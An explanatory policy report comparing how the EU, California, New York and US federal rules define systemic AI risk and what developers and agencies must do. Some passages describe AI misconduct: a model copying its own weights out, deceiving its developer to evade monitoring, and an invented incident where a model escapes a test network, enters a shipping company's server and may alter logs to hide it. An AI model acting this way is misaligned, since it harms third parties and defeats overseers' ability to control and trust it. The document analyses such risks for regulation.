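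The Bank of England considered three scenarios. In the best, defenders fix flaws faster than attackers can use them. In the middle one, large firms cope, but trouble at smaller shared suppliers or telecoms companies spreads to many institutions. In the worst, unfixed flaws pile up and attackers exploit the same ones at several firms at once.

All three involve far more repairs, and a hurried repair can take down a payment system. The security company Palo Alto Networks normally reports fewer than five vulnerabilities a month in its products. In May 2026 it reported 26, and AI models had found most of them. Banks that run the software would have to install and test the fixes even if no attacker used the vulnerabilities.

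Regulators don't have good data on how likely most of these events are. In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board said monitoring was at an "early stage" and that correlated trading and dependence on suppliers were particularly hard to track, according to Insurance Journal's *AI’s Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025).

The Bank also worries about companies' borrowing to build data centres. In July its staff modelled a 45% fall in US share prices after investors lost faith in AI profits. In this scenario UK output fell by 2.2 percentage points, although British banks had already withstood comparable stress tests. By November the Bank expected the largest technology companies to issue more than $305 billion in AI-related bonds during 2026, over twice the previous year's total, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat*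 (2026). A crash in that debt could be systemic even if every model were safe, so a law about dangerous models would not prevent it.

### What financial authorities did in 2026

After Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, said the company might have "found a way to crack the whole cyber risk world open". In the industry's first official reaction, a group of financial institutions convened by the Bank met on April 22 to discuss the model and declared itself "prepared", Bloomberg reported in *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026).

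On May 7 the IMF warned that extreme losses from cyberattacks could cause funding strains and raise doubts about firms' solvency, according to The Star's *IMF warns of 'inevitable' AI-powered threats to global financial system* (2026). CMS's *AI and Cyber Risk* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed, at Bailey's request, to brief members of the Financial Stability Board on weaknesses that Mythos had found in the financial system's defences.

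The most specific advice came on May 15, in a joint statement from the Bank, the Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British financial firms. Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE, FCA and HM Treasury publish joint statement on frontier AI models* (2026) dates and summarises it. The authorities told financial firms to:

- make sure that their boards understand the risks from frontier AI;
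- find and fix flaws faster, with automation where appropriate;
- keep track of outside software, including open-source code;
- restrict access to their systems and consider AI-enabled defences;
- be able to recover quickly from an attack.

The statement applied existing resilience rules and did not create new ones. On June 10 the Financial Stability Board opened a consultation on 12 "sound practices" for financial institutions that adopt AI (Regulation Tomorrow, *FSB consults on sound practices for responsible adoption of AI*, 2026).

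At the end of June the Bank's deputy governor, Sarah Breeden, went further and signalled that AI agents might need their own rules. She said existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents", and thought it unrealistic for a person to approve everything an agent does (quoted in teiss' *Bank of England sees growing risks to financial stability from AI*). In July the Bank asked whether the most important services need a backup that could provide a minimum level of service after an attack.

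Bailey wrote to G20 finance officials with the warning about faster and cheaper attacks. Slashdot reported the letter on August 31 in *Bank of England Chief Warns New AI Models Threaten Global Financial Stability* (2026). The Bank of England's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) added that agents and models with downloadable weights had become more sophisticated, and that recent incidents showed how hard agents are to control.

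In the United States, the Council discussed AI and cybersecurity at its July meeting, and the Treasury leads a new cybersecurity clearinghouse.

Most of the British advice is for banks, which can repair their own systems but can't make a model supplier more reliable. The UK does have a legal tool for suppliers, the Critical Third Parties regime, which can cover companies outside the financial sector. In April a parliamentary committee criticised the finance ministry for not committing to bring major AI and cloud companies into the regime before the end of 2026. In July the Bank of England was still stressing the importance of putting the regime into operation.

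### When a model that banks rely on fails

Suppose ten banks send $100 billion of payments a day and use the same frontier model to check half of that money for fraud. The developer discovers a fault and takes the model offline for three days. Staff can check only a tenth of those payments by hand, so each day the banks hold up

$50 billion × 0.9 = $45 billion.

All the money arrives once the model is back. The first day's payments are three days late, the second day's two and the third day's one. At 5% annual interest, the delay costs

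$45 billion × (3 + 2 + 1) × 0.05 ÷ 365 ≈ $37 million.

That is a small sum for ten banks, but it doesn't include the effects on those waiting for the money. An employer may miss payroll, and a company may miss a loan payment. If lenders can't tell which borrowers are only waiting for money and which are going bankrupt, they may cut off credit to both.

At that point the outage is systemic in the financial sense. The Bank of England's July report mentions the precautionary shutdown of a shared service as a way disruption can spread. The US Council might hesitate to call the outage systemic under its proposed test, since three days of late payments may not severely damage the whole economy, but a longer outage could.

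The AI definitions give a different answer:

| Instrument | How it treats the economy | Does the outage count? |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (rescinded) | "National economic security" | Probably not, because the danger doesn't come from a task the model performs well |
| AI Act | Significant impact on the Union market | Probably not, because weaker models can go offline too |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | More than $1 billion of damage to or loss of property | No, because the model did nothing on the list of dangerous behaviours |
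| Executive Order 14409 | Considers only hacking ability | No |

"Economic security" also has a narrow meaning in US national security law. Bessent explains that it refers to secure domestic production and reliable access to the resources that maintain the country's standard of living. A short payments failure would hardly affect either. Bessent wants the Council to treat economic security as part of financial stability, but that wouldn't change what Biden's order covered.

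The EU result is the most debatable, because the outage affects the market and spreads through products built on the model, and the AI Act's recital on systemic risk mentions disruption of critical sectors. But the outage is no worse than the failure of an old fraud filter on which all the banks relied. The risk is therefore not specific to the model's capabilities, even if the banks gave it this job only because it was more capable than older models.

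In a second case, a frontier model acting without supervision breaks into the supplier's computers and destroys $2 billion worth of the banks' data. Payments stop for the same three days, so a bank waiting for its money sees little difference between the two cases. This time, though, California's definition probably covers the harm, and so does the EU's, because every signatory of the Code of Practice has to assess the risk of large-scale cyberattacks.

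Leaving the outage to financial regulators makes some sense, because they can require banks to keep a backup and rehearse using it. But they still need to know how many banks use each model, and the AI laws are little help with that. Even under the AI Act's test of 10,000 business users, ten of the largest banks would count as only ten users.

### Whether job losses count

The EU, California and New York definitions do not mention job losses, and neither do the two presidential orders. Financial authorities have started to study job losses. The Council discussed AI's implications for the labour market at its July meeting, and the Bank of England left the subject to later work. Neither institution's account described job losses as a systemic risk.

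The financial argument for including them is that people without wages can't repay their debts. Take a bank whose capital, the cushion that absorbs its losses, equals 5% of its mortgage lending. If 5% of its borrowers lose their jobs, a fifth of those default and the bank loses 30% of each loan, the total loss is

0.05 × 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.3% of its lending,

which the bank can easily absorb. If a quarter of its borrowers lose their jobs, half of those default and falling house prices raise the loss on each loan to 50%, the total is

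0.25 × 0.50 × 0.50 = 6.25%,

and the bank fails. Other banks would be losing money at the same time, and each would have reason to lend less, which would cost more people their jobs. Bessent accepts the general point that a falling standard of living can contribute to financial instability. The Council now has a working group that looks for early signs of stress in household finances.

There are also reasons for doubt. The Bank of England considers British household debt low by historical standards, and thinks only a severe shock would bring the repayment burden back near its earlier peaks. In September, Treasury staff told the Council that American households' finances were broadly healthy, according to *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026). If AI speeds up economic growth, higher incomes elsewhere would make debts easier to repay. If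 job losses were spread over ten years, banks and governments would also have time to adjust.

Job losses fit California's definition very badly, because they result from thousands of employers' decisions rather than a single incident, and because future wages aren't normally property. Job losses fit the EU's definition better than the bank outage does. If only the most advanced models can replace accountants or programmers, the risk is specific to those models' capabilities. It could also affect the whole market and spread through the products that employers buy.

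A developer that accepted this argument would have trouble acting on it. It can train a model to refuse requests about pathogens, but it can't reduce the risk to accountants in the same way without making the model worse at the accounting its customers pay for.

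## What developers must do

Companies that develop the most advanced models have similar duties in the EU, California and New York. They must write a safety framework, assess their models, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The biggest difference is who sees the results. In the EU, companies send detailed documents to officials, who can disagree that a risk is acceptable. In the two states, large developers publish their plans and must follow them. The US federal government relies on voluntary commitments.

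The EU's requirements come from Article 55 of the AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four duties: evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the model secure, physically and against hackers. Article 55 gives little detail, so most of the specific EU rules below come from the safety chapter of the Code of Practice, which only its signatories have promised to follow.

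### The safety framework

Under the Code, a company's framework sets out how it will keep systemic risks acceptable. The company divides each risk into tiers and explains which tiers it would accept and what safeguards a model needs at each one. It also has to estimate when it will have a model above the highest tier its models have reached so far.

Under the European Commission's text, a company must approve its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model and at least two weeks before release. A company that gives notice on March 1 because it is about to start training therefore needs a framework by March 29, even if the model won't be ready until autumn. The company must send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approval. It must then review the framework at least every 12 months and record any occasions when it didn't follow it.

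The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" covering ten topics, including how the company decides that a model could pose a catastrophic risk, how it uses outside assessors, and how it would deal with a model that gets around its oversight. The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version within 30 days and justify the change. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes New York's framework duty as identical.

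The public can learn more from the state frameworks, because signatories of the EU Code publish only a summary of their own frameworks, and only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

The state laws require a company to describe its approach but set no minimum level of safety. A developer could set its threshold for biological weapons so high that no model would ever reach it, and still comply by following its own framework. However, a developer that promises to bring in outside testers before every release breaks the law the first time it skips them, which gives companies a reason to promise little. The 30-day rule reduces this problem, because a company that weakens an existing promise has to do so publicly and explain why.

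The EU approach is stronger here because a company has to persuade the AI Office that its risks are acceptable. But the Code doesn't set a numerical limit for acceptable risk either, so a lot depends on whether the office has enough experts to challenge the company's experts.

### Reports at release

A signatory of the Code also writes a *model report* for each model and gives the AI Office access to it by the time the model goes on the market. Among other things, the report contains:

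- a detailed justification for why the model's risks are acceptable, with the safety margins, and the conditions under which it would no longer hold;
- the results of every relevant test, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each;
- any available reports from outside evaluators, or the company's reasons for not using any;
- how the company expects to develop the model over the next six months.

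The requirement to provide random samples prevents a company from picking only the examples that make its model look safe. A signatory can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith. It must still promptly send its reasons for going ahead with the release, but the model could be on sale for three weeks before officials see the test results.

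A company normally sends an updated report every six months for its most capable models. It also has to update the report before releasing a deliberate change that undermines the original justification.

California's equivalent is the transparency report, which developers must publish before or when they release a frontier model or a substantially modified version of one. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and to what extent outside evaluators were involved. A system card can serve as the transparency report if it contains the required information. Developers may redact trade secrets and details whose disclosure would endanger security. If they do, they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

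The duty arises when a company "deploys" a model, which means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Access mainly for testing doesn't count, so a developer can give a model to Britain's AI Security Institute without publishing anything. Giving it to a few companies to use probably counts, even if the public never gets access.

### Assessing risk before release and during internal use

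Companies that sign the Code assess a model throughout its life. During development they run lighter tests at points they choose in advance, for instance whenever training compute reaches a certain level. Before release they go through a full process:

1. Identify the systemic risks.
2. Analyse each one, using tests of the model and other evidence.
3. Decide whether the risks are acceptable.
4. If they aren't, add safeguards and start again from step 1.

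The Code's examples of safeguards include filtering the training data, monitoring the model's inputs and outputs, training the model to refuse some requests, and releasing it first to a small group of vetted users. Safeguards must withstand deliberate attempts to get around them, so a refusal that a well-known trick can defeat is not enough.

A model can be dangerous before any customer uses it. Its developer might let it write software or run experiments, with access to systems that outsiders can't use. SB 53 therefore requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer gives the office in writing. They are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law.

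This duty is weaker than it looks, partly because the state may receive a summary only after the model is public. If a company reports quarterly, starts using a model internally on January 4, assesses it in February and releases it on March 15, the state might not receive the summary until March 31. The words "any assessment" also suggest that a company with no assessment has nothing to send. But the company can't safely skip the assessment, because its framework must describe how it assesses internal use, and it must follow that framework.

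California may still find out about some models before the EU does. The Code's model report covers internal use, including use in developing other models, but it isn't due until the model goes on the market. If a company used a model only internally for a year, it would have to send California up to four summaries. The AI Office would have the company's framework and probably a notification about the model's compute, but not necessarily a model report.

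### Protecting the model from theft

Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the developer's monitoring and try to train away its refusals. The developer can't take the weights back. Signatories of the Code therefore set a *security goal*, a statement of which attackers they intend to keep out.

At a minimum, the security goal has to cover insiders and a fairly capable outside group. The glossary in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* describes this group as comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. The group already has major infrastructure for cyberattacks but no access to the company. A signatory has to plan for foreign intelligence services, which can spend far more, only if it expects them to attack. Insiders include disgruntled employees and AI models, since a model might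 try to copy its own weights out of the company.

A signatory doesn't have to protect a model from theft if anyone can download a more capable one. Protecting it would achieve little, because a thief could download the better model instead. But it's unclear how this exemption applies when the downloadable model is better at programming and worse at biology.

California and New York set no comparable minimum. A large developer must describe in its framework how it protects "unreleased model weights", and it must do what it describes.

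The states are also less likely to hear about the theft of a frontier model's weights. If nobody is hurt, the theft normally isn't a reportable incident in either state, whereas a signatory of the Code would have to tell the AI Office within five days. This is probably the most serious gap in the state laws, since officials would want to know about the theft before the thieves used the model.

### Reporting incidents

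California and New York require developers to report "critical safety incidents". *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* gives New York's deadline as 72 hours, and the encyclopedia article *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* adds that the deadline is shorter when there is imminent danger.

| Regime | What happened | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
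| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights | 5 days |
| EU Code | Someone's death | 10 days |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |
| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
| California | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours |
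| New York | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |
| New York | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours |

Signatories of the Code report incidents to the AI Office and, where relevant, to national authorities. The deadline runs from when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm counts as awareness. The first report covers the basic facts and the company's response, and a full analysis of the cause can come later. The company sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

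In California, the report goes to the Office of Emergency Services. If there is imminent danger, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. New York's reports go to a new office within the Department of Financial Services.

Both states recognise the same four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or copies them out, and this results in death or injury;
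- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury;
- the model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception don't count.

The first three items all require that someone has already been harmed. The 24-hour rule is meant for emergencies, but it applies only to a critical safety incident. If a model escapes its developer's control and starts interfering with a hospital's equipment, the developer might have no duty to warn anyone until a patient is injured, unless the model also deceived the company. The legislature probably didn't intend this. Deleting "causing death or bodily injury" from the third item would fix the problem, though the state would then get reports of many harmless escapes.

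The Code requires developers to report far more kinds of incidents than California's law does. If a signatory suspects that its chatbot's advice contributed to one person's suicide, it has ten days to report the death in the EU. In California it wouldn't have to report the death, because nobody stole the model or lost control of it.

SB 53 also lets the Office of Emergency Services accept a federal reporting standard in place of the state's if the federal one is at least as strict. A developer that chose this option would meet California's reporting requirement by following the federal standard, and failing to follow it would violate California law.

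### Employees who report dangers

Safety staff may know about a danger long before officials do. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from retaliating against them for reporting a danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager, or from using contracts to prevent such reports. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the law's transparency rules or that a catastrophic risk creates a "specific and substantial danger" to the public.

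If the employee sues and shows that the report contributed to, say, a dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers also have to run an internal channel for anonymous reports, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and share reports every quarter with directors, except any director accused in the report.

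These protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who discovers a danger isn't covered, although California's general whistleblower law still protects people who report violations. For covered employees, the definition of a critical safety incident is slightly broader than for developers' own reports, because it also includes incidents involving foundation models below the compute threshold and thefts of weights that cause only property damage.

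New York's law has no such protections, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). It instead adds a registration program in which developers give the state information about their companies.

In the EU, employees depend mainly on a 2019 directive that protects whistleblowers in general. The Code mentions a promise not to retaliate, but only as one example of a healthy "risk culture". The experts who chaired its drafting wrote that existing legal protections were limited.

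### Penalties and start dates

| Regime | When the duties start | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | August 2, 2025; August 2, 2027 for models already on the market by then | 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California | January 1, 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York | January 1, 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

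The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes the year before EU enforcement began as time for companies to work with the AI Office on meeting the standards.

The gap between the penalties is enormous. For a company with €20 billion in annual turnover, the EU maximum is

€20 billion × 0.03 = €600 million.

California would have to prove hundreds of violations to reach a similar figure. The state can penalise a large developer for failing to publish or send a required document, misleading the public, failing to report an incident, or not following its own framework. SB 53 doesn't explain how to count violations, so if a company ignores its framework for a month, a court will have to decide whether that counts as one violation or one for each day.

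New York's original RAISE Act would have let the attorney general seek up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Amendments cut those maximums to $1 million and $3 million. For the largest companies, the state penalties probably matter less than the embarrassment of a public lawsuit.

### What signing the Code does

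Signing the Code does not prove that a company complies with the AI Act, and the Code states that even following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. Article 55 gives a presumption of conformity to companies that follow harmonised standards, which are technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. CSET overstates the effect of signing the Code when it says that signatories get a "presumption of conformity".

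The benefits of signing the Code are mostly practical. The European Commission promises in its *General FAQ* to focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they follow the Code. A company that doesn't sign has to report its own measures and explain why they are good enough, for instance by comparing them with the Code. The Commission also warns that such companies may get more requests for information and for access to their models. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could also expect smaller fines.

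Companies can withdraw from the Code at any time. The AI Office plans to review it at least every two years, and companies can decide whether to sign any updated version.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported 26 signatories at the start, so a few seem to have left. The total overstates how many companies the safety chapter affects, because most signatories don't make models with systemic risk.

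Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. It supported that chapter but considered the rest harmful to innovation and thought the copyright rules were an overreach. It must therefore show in another way that it meets the AI Act's transparency and copyright duties.

Meta refused to sign the Code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. He was partly right, since Article 55 doesn't mention random samples or a five-day deadline. But someone has to decide what an "adequate" level of cybersecurity is, and without the Code, Meta has to make its own case to the Commission with less certainty about the answer. The Chinese companies Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek have not signed either, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

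### The federal commitments

Under Executive Order 14409, developers can give the government early access to a covered frontier model and help choose the "trusted partners" who get access next, but neither is legally required.

Early access can start up to 30 days before the planned release to those partners, not before the public release. If the partners are due to get a model on March 1, the government could have it from January 30. If the partners then use it for six weeks, the public gets it on April 12.

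The order makes access to an unreleased model subject to requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. These address a concern developers may have that a model they hand over could also be stolen from whoever receives it.

The details are in the unpublished framework that the White House discussed with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others on August 4. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that only a select group of companies would know them. Smaller developers were unhappy about this, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026). Companies that haven't seen the terms can hardly volunteer for the scheme. In September, a coalition letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) urged Trump to publish the framework.

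The other federal commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page document that Trump and six executives signed on September 29, 2026. The executives were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

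1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all this and receives the reports.

The companies also agreed to make sure that their models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Several of them had recently disclosed such incidents.

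Trump called the accord "morally binding". Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) noted in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. For example, companies that follow the EU Code can meet its oversight rules partly by making a board committee responsible for systemic risk. The accord's outside audit of a company's controls adds more, since the Code's outside evaluators mainly test models. The accord also matters more for Meta, which hasn't signed the Code.

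Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that he was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing". Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Their doubts seem justified, because a company that breaks the accord faces no legal penalty. The accord leaves open the possibility that its steps will later become law.

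The White House has at least followed it up through its AI task force, which met the six companies and set a deadline for choosing auditors, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The deadline is December 31. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reported that the companies had also set dates in January for control standards and board reviews, so they will apparently hire the auditors before they settle the control standards.

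State law could make some of these promises legally binding. If a large developer includes the accord's outside audit, or any other promise, in its California framework, it violates SB 53 if it fails to keep that promise. A company could also violate the ban on misleading statements by falsely telling the public that an auditor had approved its controls for catastrophic risk.

### An invented incident: a model reaches an outside computer

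Suppose that on Monday, February 1, 2027, a large frontier developer learns that one of its models got out of a badly configured test network during an internal hacking test, logged in to a shipping company's server and copied some files. Nobody was hurt. The developer has signed both the Code and the accord, operates partly in New York, and plans to release the model in the EU and the United States that spring.

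In the EU, the most relevant deadline is the five-day limit for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach, which ends on Saturday, February 6. If the incident is still unresolved, an update is due four weeks after the first report, by March 6. The deadline would have been February 3 if the model had seriously and irreversibly disrupted a power grid.

It's uncertain whether the company has to report at all. The AI Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as death, serious damage to property, or a breach of rules that protect fundamental rights. The definition doesn't mention cybersecurity breaches, and DLA Piper (2025), which quotes it, notes that industry has criticised its terms as vague. Under the Code's glossary, the Act's definitions prevail if the two conflict. The company could well have infringed rules that protect fundamental rights if the files contained personal data,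 but the argument for reporting is weaker if they were old delivery schedules. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions the Code leaves unanswered.

It is also unclear whether the deadline applies to this model, because the Act's duties fall on companies that place models on the EU market, and this model isn't on the market yet. The Code covers a model's whole life, including development before release, so a signatory that plans to sell the model in the EU should assume that the deadline applies. The case for applying the deadline would be weaker if the signatory never meant to release the model.

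The company might instead decide that this was a *near miss*, meaning that a serious incident could have happened but didn't. It then has no five-day deadline, but it must take the near miss into account in its risk assessments. If the near miss undermines the safety case for a similar model already on sale, the company must also update that model's report and send it to the AI Office. Reporting by February 6 is the safer choice, particularly as a report is not an admission of wrongdoing under the Code.

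On these facts, the company probably doesn't have to report the incident in California or New York. Nobody stole the model's weights, and there was no death, injury or catastrophe. The model evaded control, but that isn't reportable without an injury.

The answer could change if engineers find that the model altered its logs to hide what it had done, because that is deception against the developer. The exception for tests covers only those designed to provoke deception, and this one was about hacking. If the deception also demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk", and the company discovered it on February 1, New York's deadline is Thursday, February 4, and California's is February 16. Because the two states use the same definition, the company in practice has three days to decide for both.

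California may also learn of the incident through the summaries of internal risk. If the company assesses whether the escape points to a catastrophic risk from internal use, it has to include that assessment in its next summary, perhaps at the end of March. SB 53 doesn't define "internal use", so the company could argue that a test doesn't count.

Neither Executive Order 14409 nor the accord sets a deadline for the company to notify the federal government. Under the accord, the company's internal team should make sure that someone fixes the network, and the board committee should receive a report. The order directs the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, but the main federal hacking offences require intent, which is probably missing here.

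| Whom to tell | If the model only copied files | If it also hid its actions from the developer |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | By February 6, if this is a serious incident | The same |
| New York's office | No report due | By February 4, if catastrophic risk materially increased |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | No immediate report; possibly the next quarterly summary | By February 16, on the same condition |
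| US federal government | No duty | No duty |
| The company's board committee | Under the accord, with no fixed deadline | The same |

The table doesn't include the shipping company because none of these rules expressly requires the developer to tell the company that a model broke into its server, though data-protection law might.

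## What government agencies must do

Every definition of this kind requires officials to collect developers' reports, test models, set thresholds and keep them up to date. In the United States, Biden and Trump attached deadlines to most of these tasks. Agencies finished much of what Biden asked for, but not the permanent reporting rule that his definition depended on. Under Trump's 2026 order, the White House has announced the two most important results and published few details of either.

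### What agencies finished under Biden's order

Executive Order 14110 gave the Commerce Department 90 days, until January 28, 2024, to start requiring reports on the largest models and computing clusters. The day after the deadline, the White House announced that the department was using the Defense Production Act to compel the reports, and the department ran a pilot survey of developers that year. In September 2024, the department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, but it hadn't finished the rule when Trump rescinded the order four months later. It never finalized its proposed rule on cloud companies' foreign customers either.

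Agencies did better on testing. The Commerce Department set up an AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and in August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after release. That year, the institute and its British counterpart tested one model from each company before release. The Congressional Research Service notes that the agreements didn't cover every frontier company or provide for public transparency about the tests, though the institute did publish its findings on both models.

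| Task under Executive Order 14110 | Result by January 2025 | After Trump rescinded the order |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce: require reports on large models and clusters | Pilot survey; permanent rule proposed but not finished | Ended |
| NIST: guidelines and testing | Institute running, with two company agreements | Continued under a new name |
| White House science office: screening of synthetic DNA orders | Framework published in April 2024 | Trump ordered a replacement in May 2025 |
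| Agencies responsible for critical infrastructure: yearly assessments of AI risks | First assessments sent to the Department of Homeland Security by January 2024 | Order's yearly requirement ended |

The DNA framework required federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences. Trump gave officials 90 days to revise or replace it, and that deadline passed in August 2025 without a new version.

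The infrastructure assessments were on time but incomplete. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found in December 2024 that none of them fully measured both how much harm an event could do and how likely it was. Ranking risks requires both, so the assessments couldn't show which dangers deserved attention first.

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It remains the government's main contact for companies that want their models tested. NIST (2026) announced expanded agreements in May and said that developers often give the center models with their safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see what the models can do. The agreements allow testing in classified settings, and experts from other agencies take part through the TRAINS Taskforce.

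So the voluntary part of Biden's program outlived the compulsory part, because companies had their own reasons to keep agreeing to tests.

### The tasks in Executive Order 14409

Trump's order of June 2, 2026, set deadlines of 30 and 60 days, which fell on July 2 and August 1. The Federal Register text contains nine main tasks.

| Task | Lead | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritize the cyber defense of national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems | July 2 |
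| Do the same for military systems | Defense Department | July 2 |
| Issue binding directives for civilian federal systems and widen access to defensive tools | Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | July 2 |
| Form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse | Treasury | July 2 |
| Look for grant money for AI that detects vulnerabilities | Office of Management and Budget | July 2 |
| Build a classified benchmark and set the threshold for a covered frontier model | National Security Agency (NSA) | August 1 |
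| Design a voluntary framework with developers | Treasury, NSA and CISA | August 1 |
| Expand hiring of cybersecurity specialists | Office of Personnel Management | August 1 |
| Prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers | Attorney General | No date |

Some of these tasks are almost impossible to fail. The first two require only "appropriate and expeditious action", and either a new security program or a memo could qualify. A later memorandum, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum NSPM 12*, re-established the Committee on National Security Systems with a chair from the National Security Council's staff. That clarifies who is in charge, but doesn't show what the committee did by July 2. The Congressional Research Service's paper, published a week after that deadline, lists the tasks but doesn't record whether anyone had finished them.

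### The clearinghouse

The clearinghouse is the most visible result so far. The White House (2026) calls it Gold Eagle and says it has begun collecting and ranking vulnerabilities. The announcement came on July 14, 12 days after the deadline, though officials may have formed the clearinghouse earlier.

A clearinghouse for software flaws is supposed to stop people duplicating work. If three companies scan the same free software with similar AI models and each finds the same 20 flaws, the volunteers who maintain the software get 60 reports and have to work out that 40 are repeats. The clearinghouse can merge the reports, check that the flaws are real, and tell the maintainers which to fix first.

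The White House's Gold Eagle initiative coordinates work on cybersecurity vulnerabilities but can't make anyone fix them. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) describes it as mainly a way to coordinate, and notes that the administration had not specified which agency would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data. According to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*, it is housed in the Treasury, with support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA.

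Data protection is a concern because attackers would want a list of serious, unfixed flaws. The Congressional Research Service warns that holding so much information about models and cyber threats in federal systems could make those systems a target.

In August, Geller (2026) reported in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* that experts considered the government's promises overblown but thought the program could help organizations decide what to repair first. Even that smaller benefit would be worthwhile. A small bank with dozens of fixes to install, for example, needs to know which flaws attackers are likely to use.

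### The benchmark and the framework

An official told The Next Web that the voluntary framework "was complete by the deadline". Unlike the benchmark and the threshold, it isn't classified, though the White House has kept it private.

Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear who would qualify as a "trusted partner" with early access, or whether foreign governments could. Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) says that most open-source developers were also uncertain, because few of them saw the preview.

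Officials began reviewing models before the framework was in place. Forlini reports that the government worked closely with OpenAI before the company released GPT-5.6 on July 9, and that Google gave the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. Hale (2026) reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* that in late June the White House was still urging Meta to join the review program that OpenAI, Google and others were already using.

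### National Security Presidential Memorandum 11

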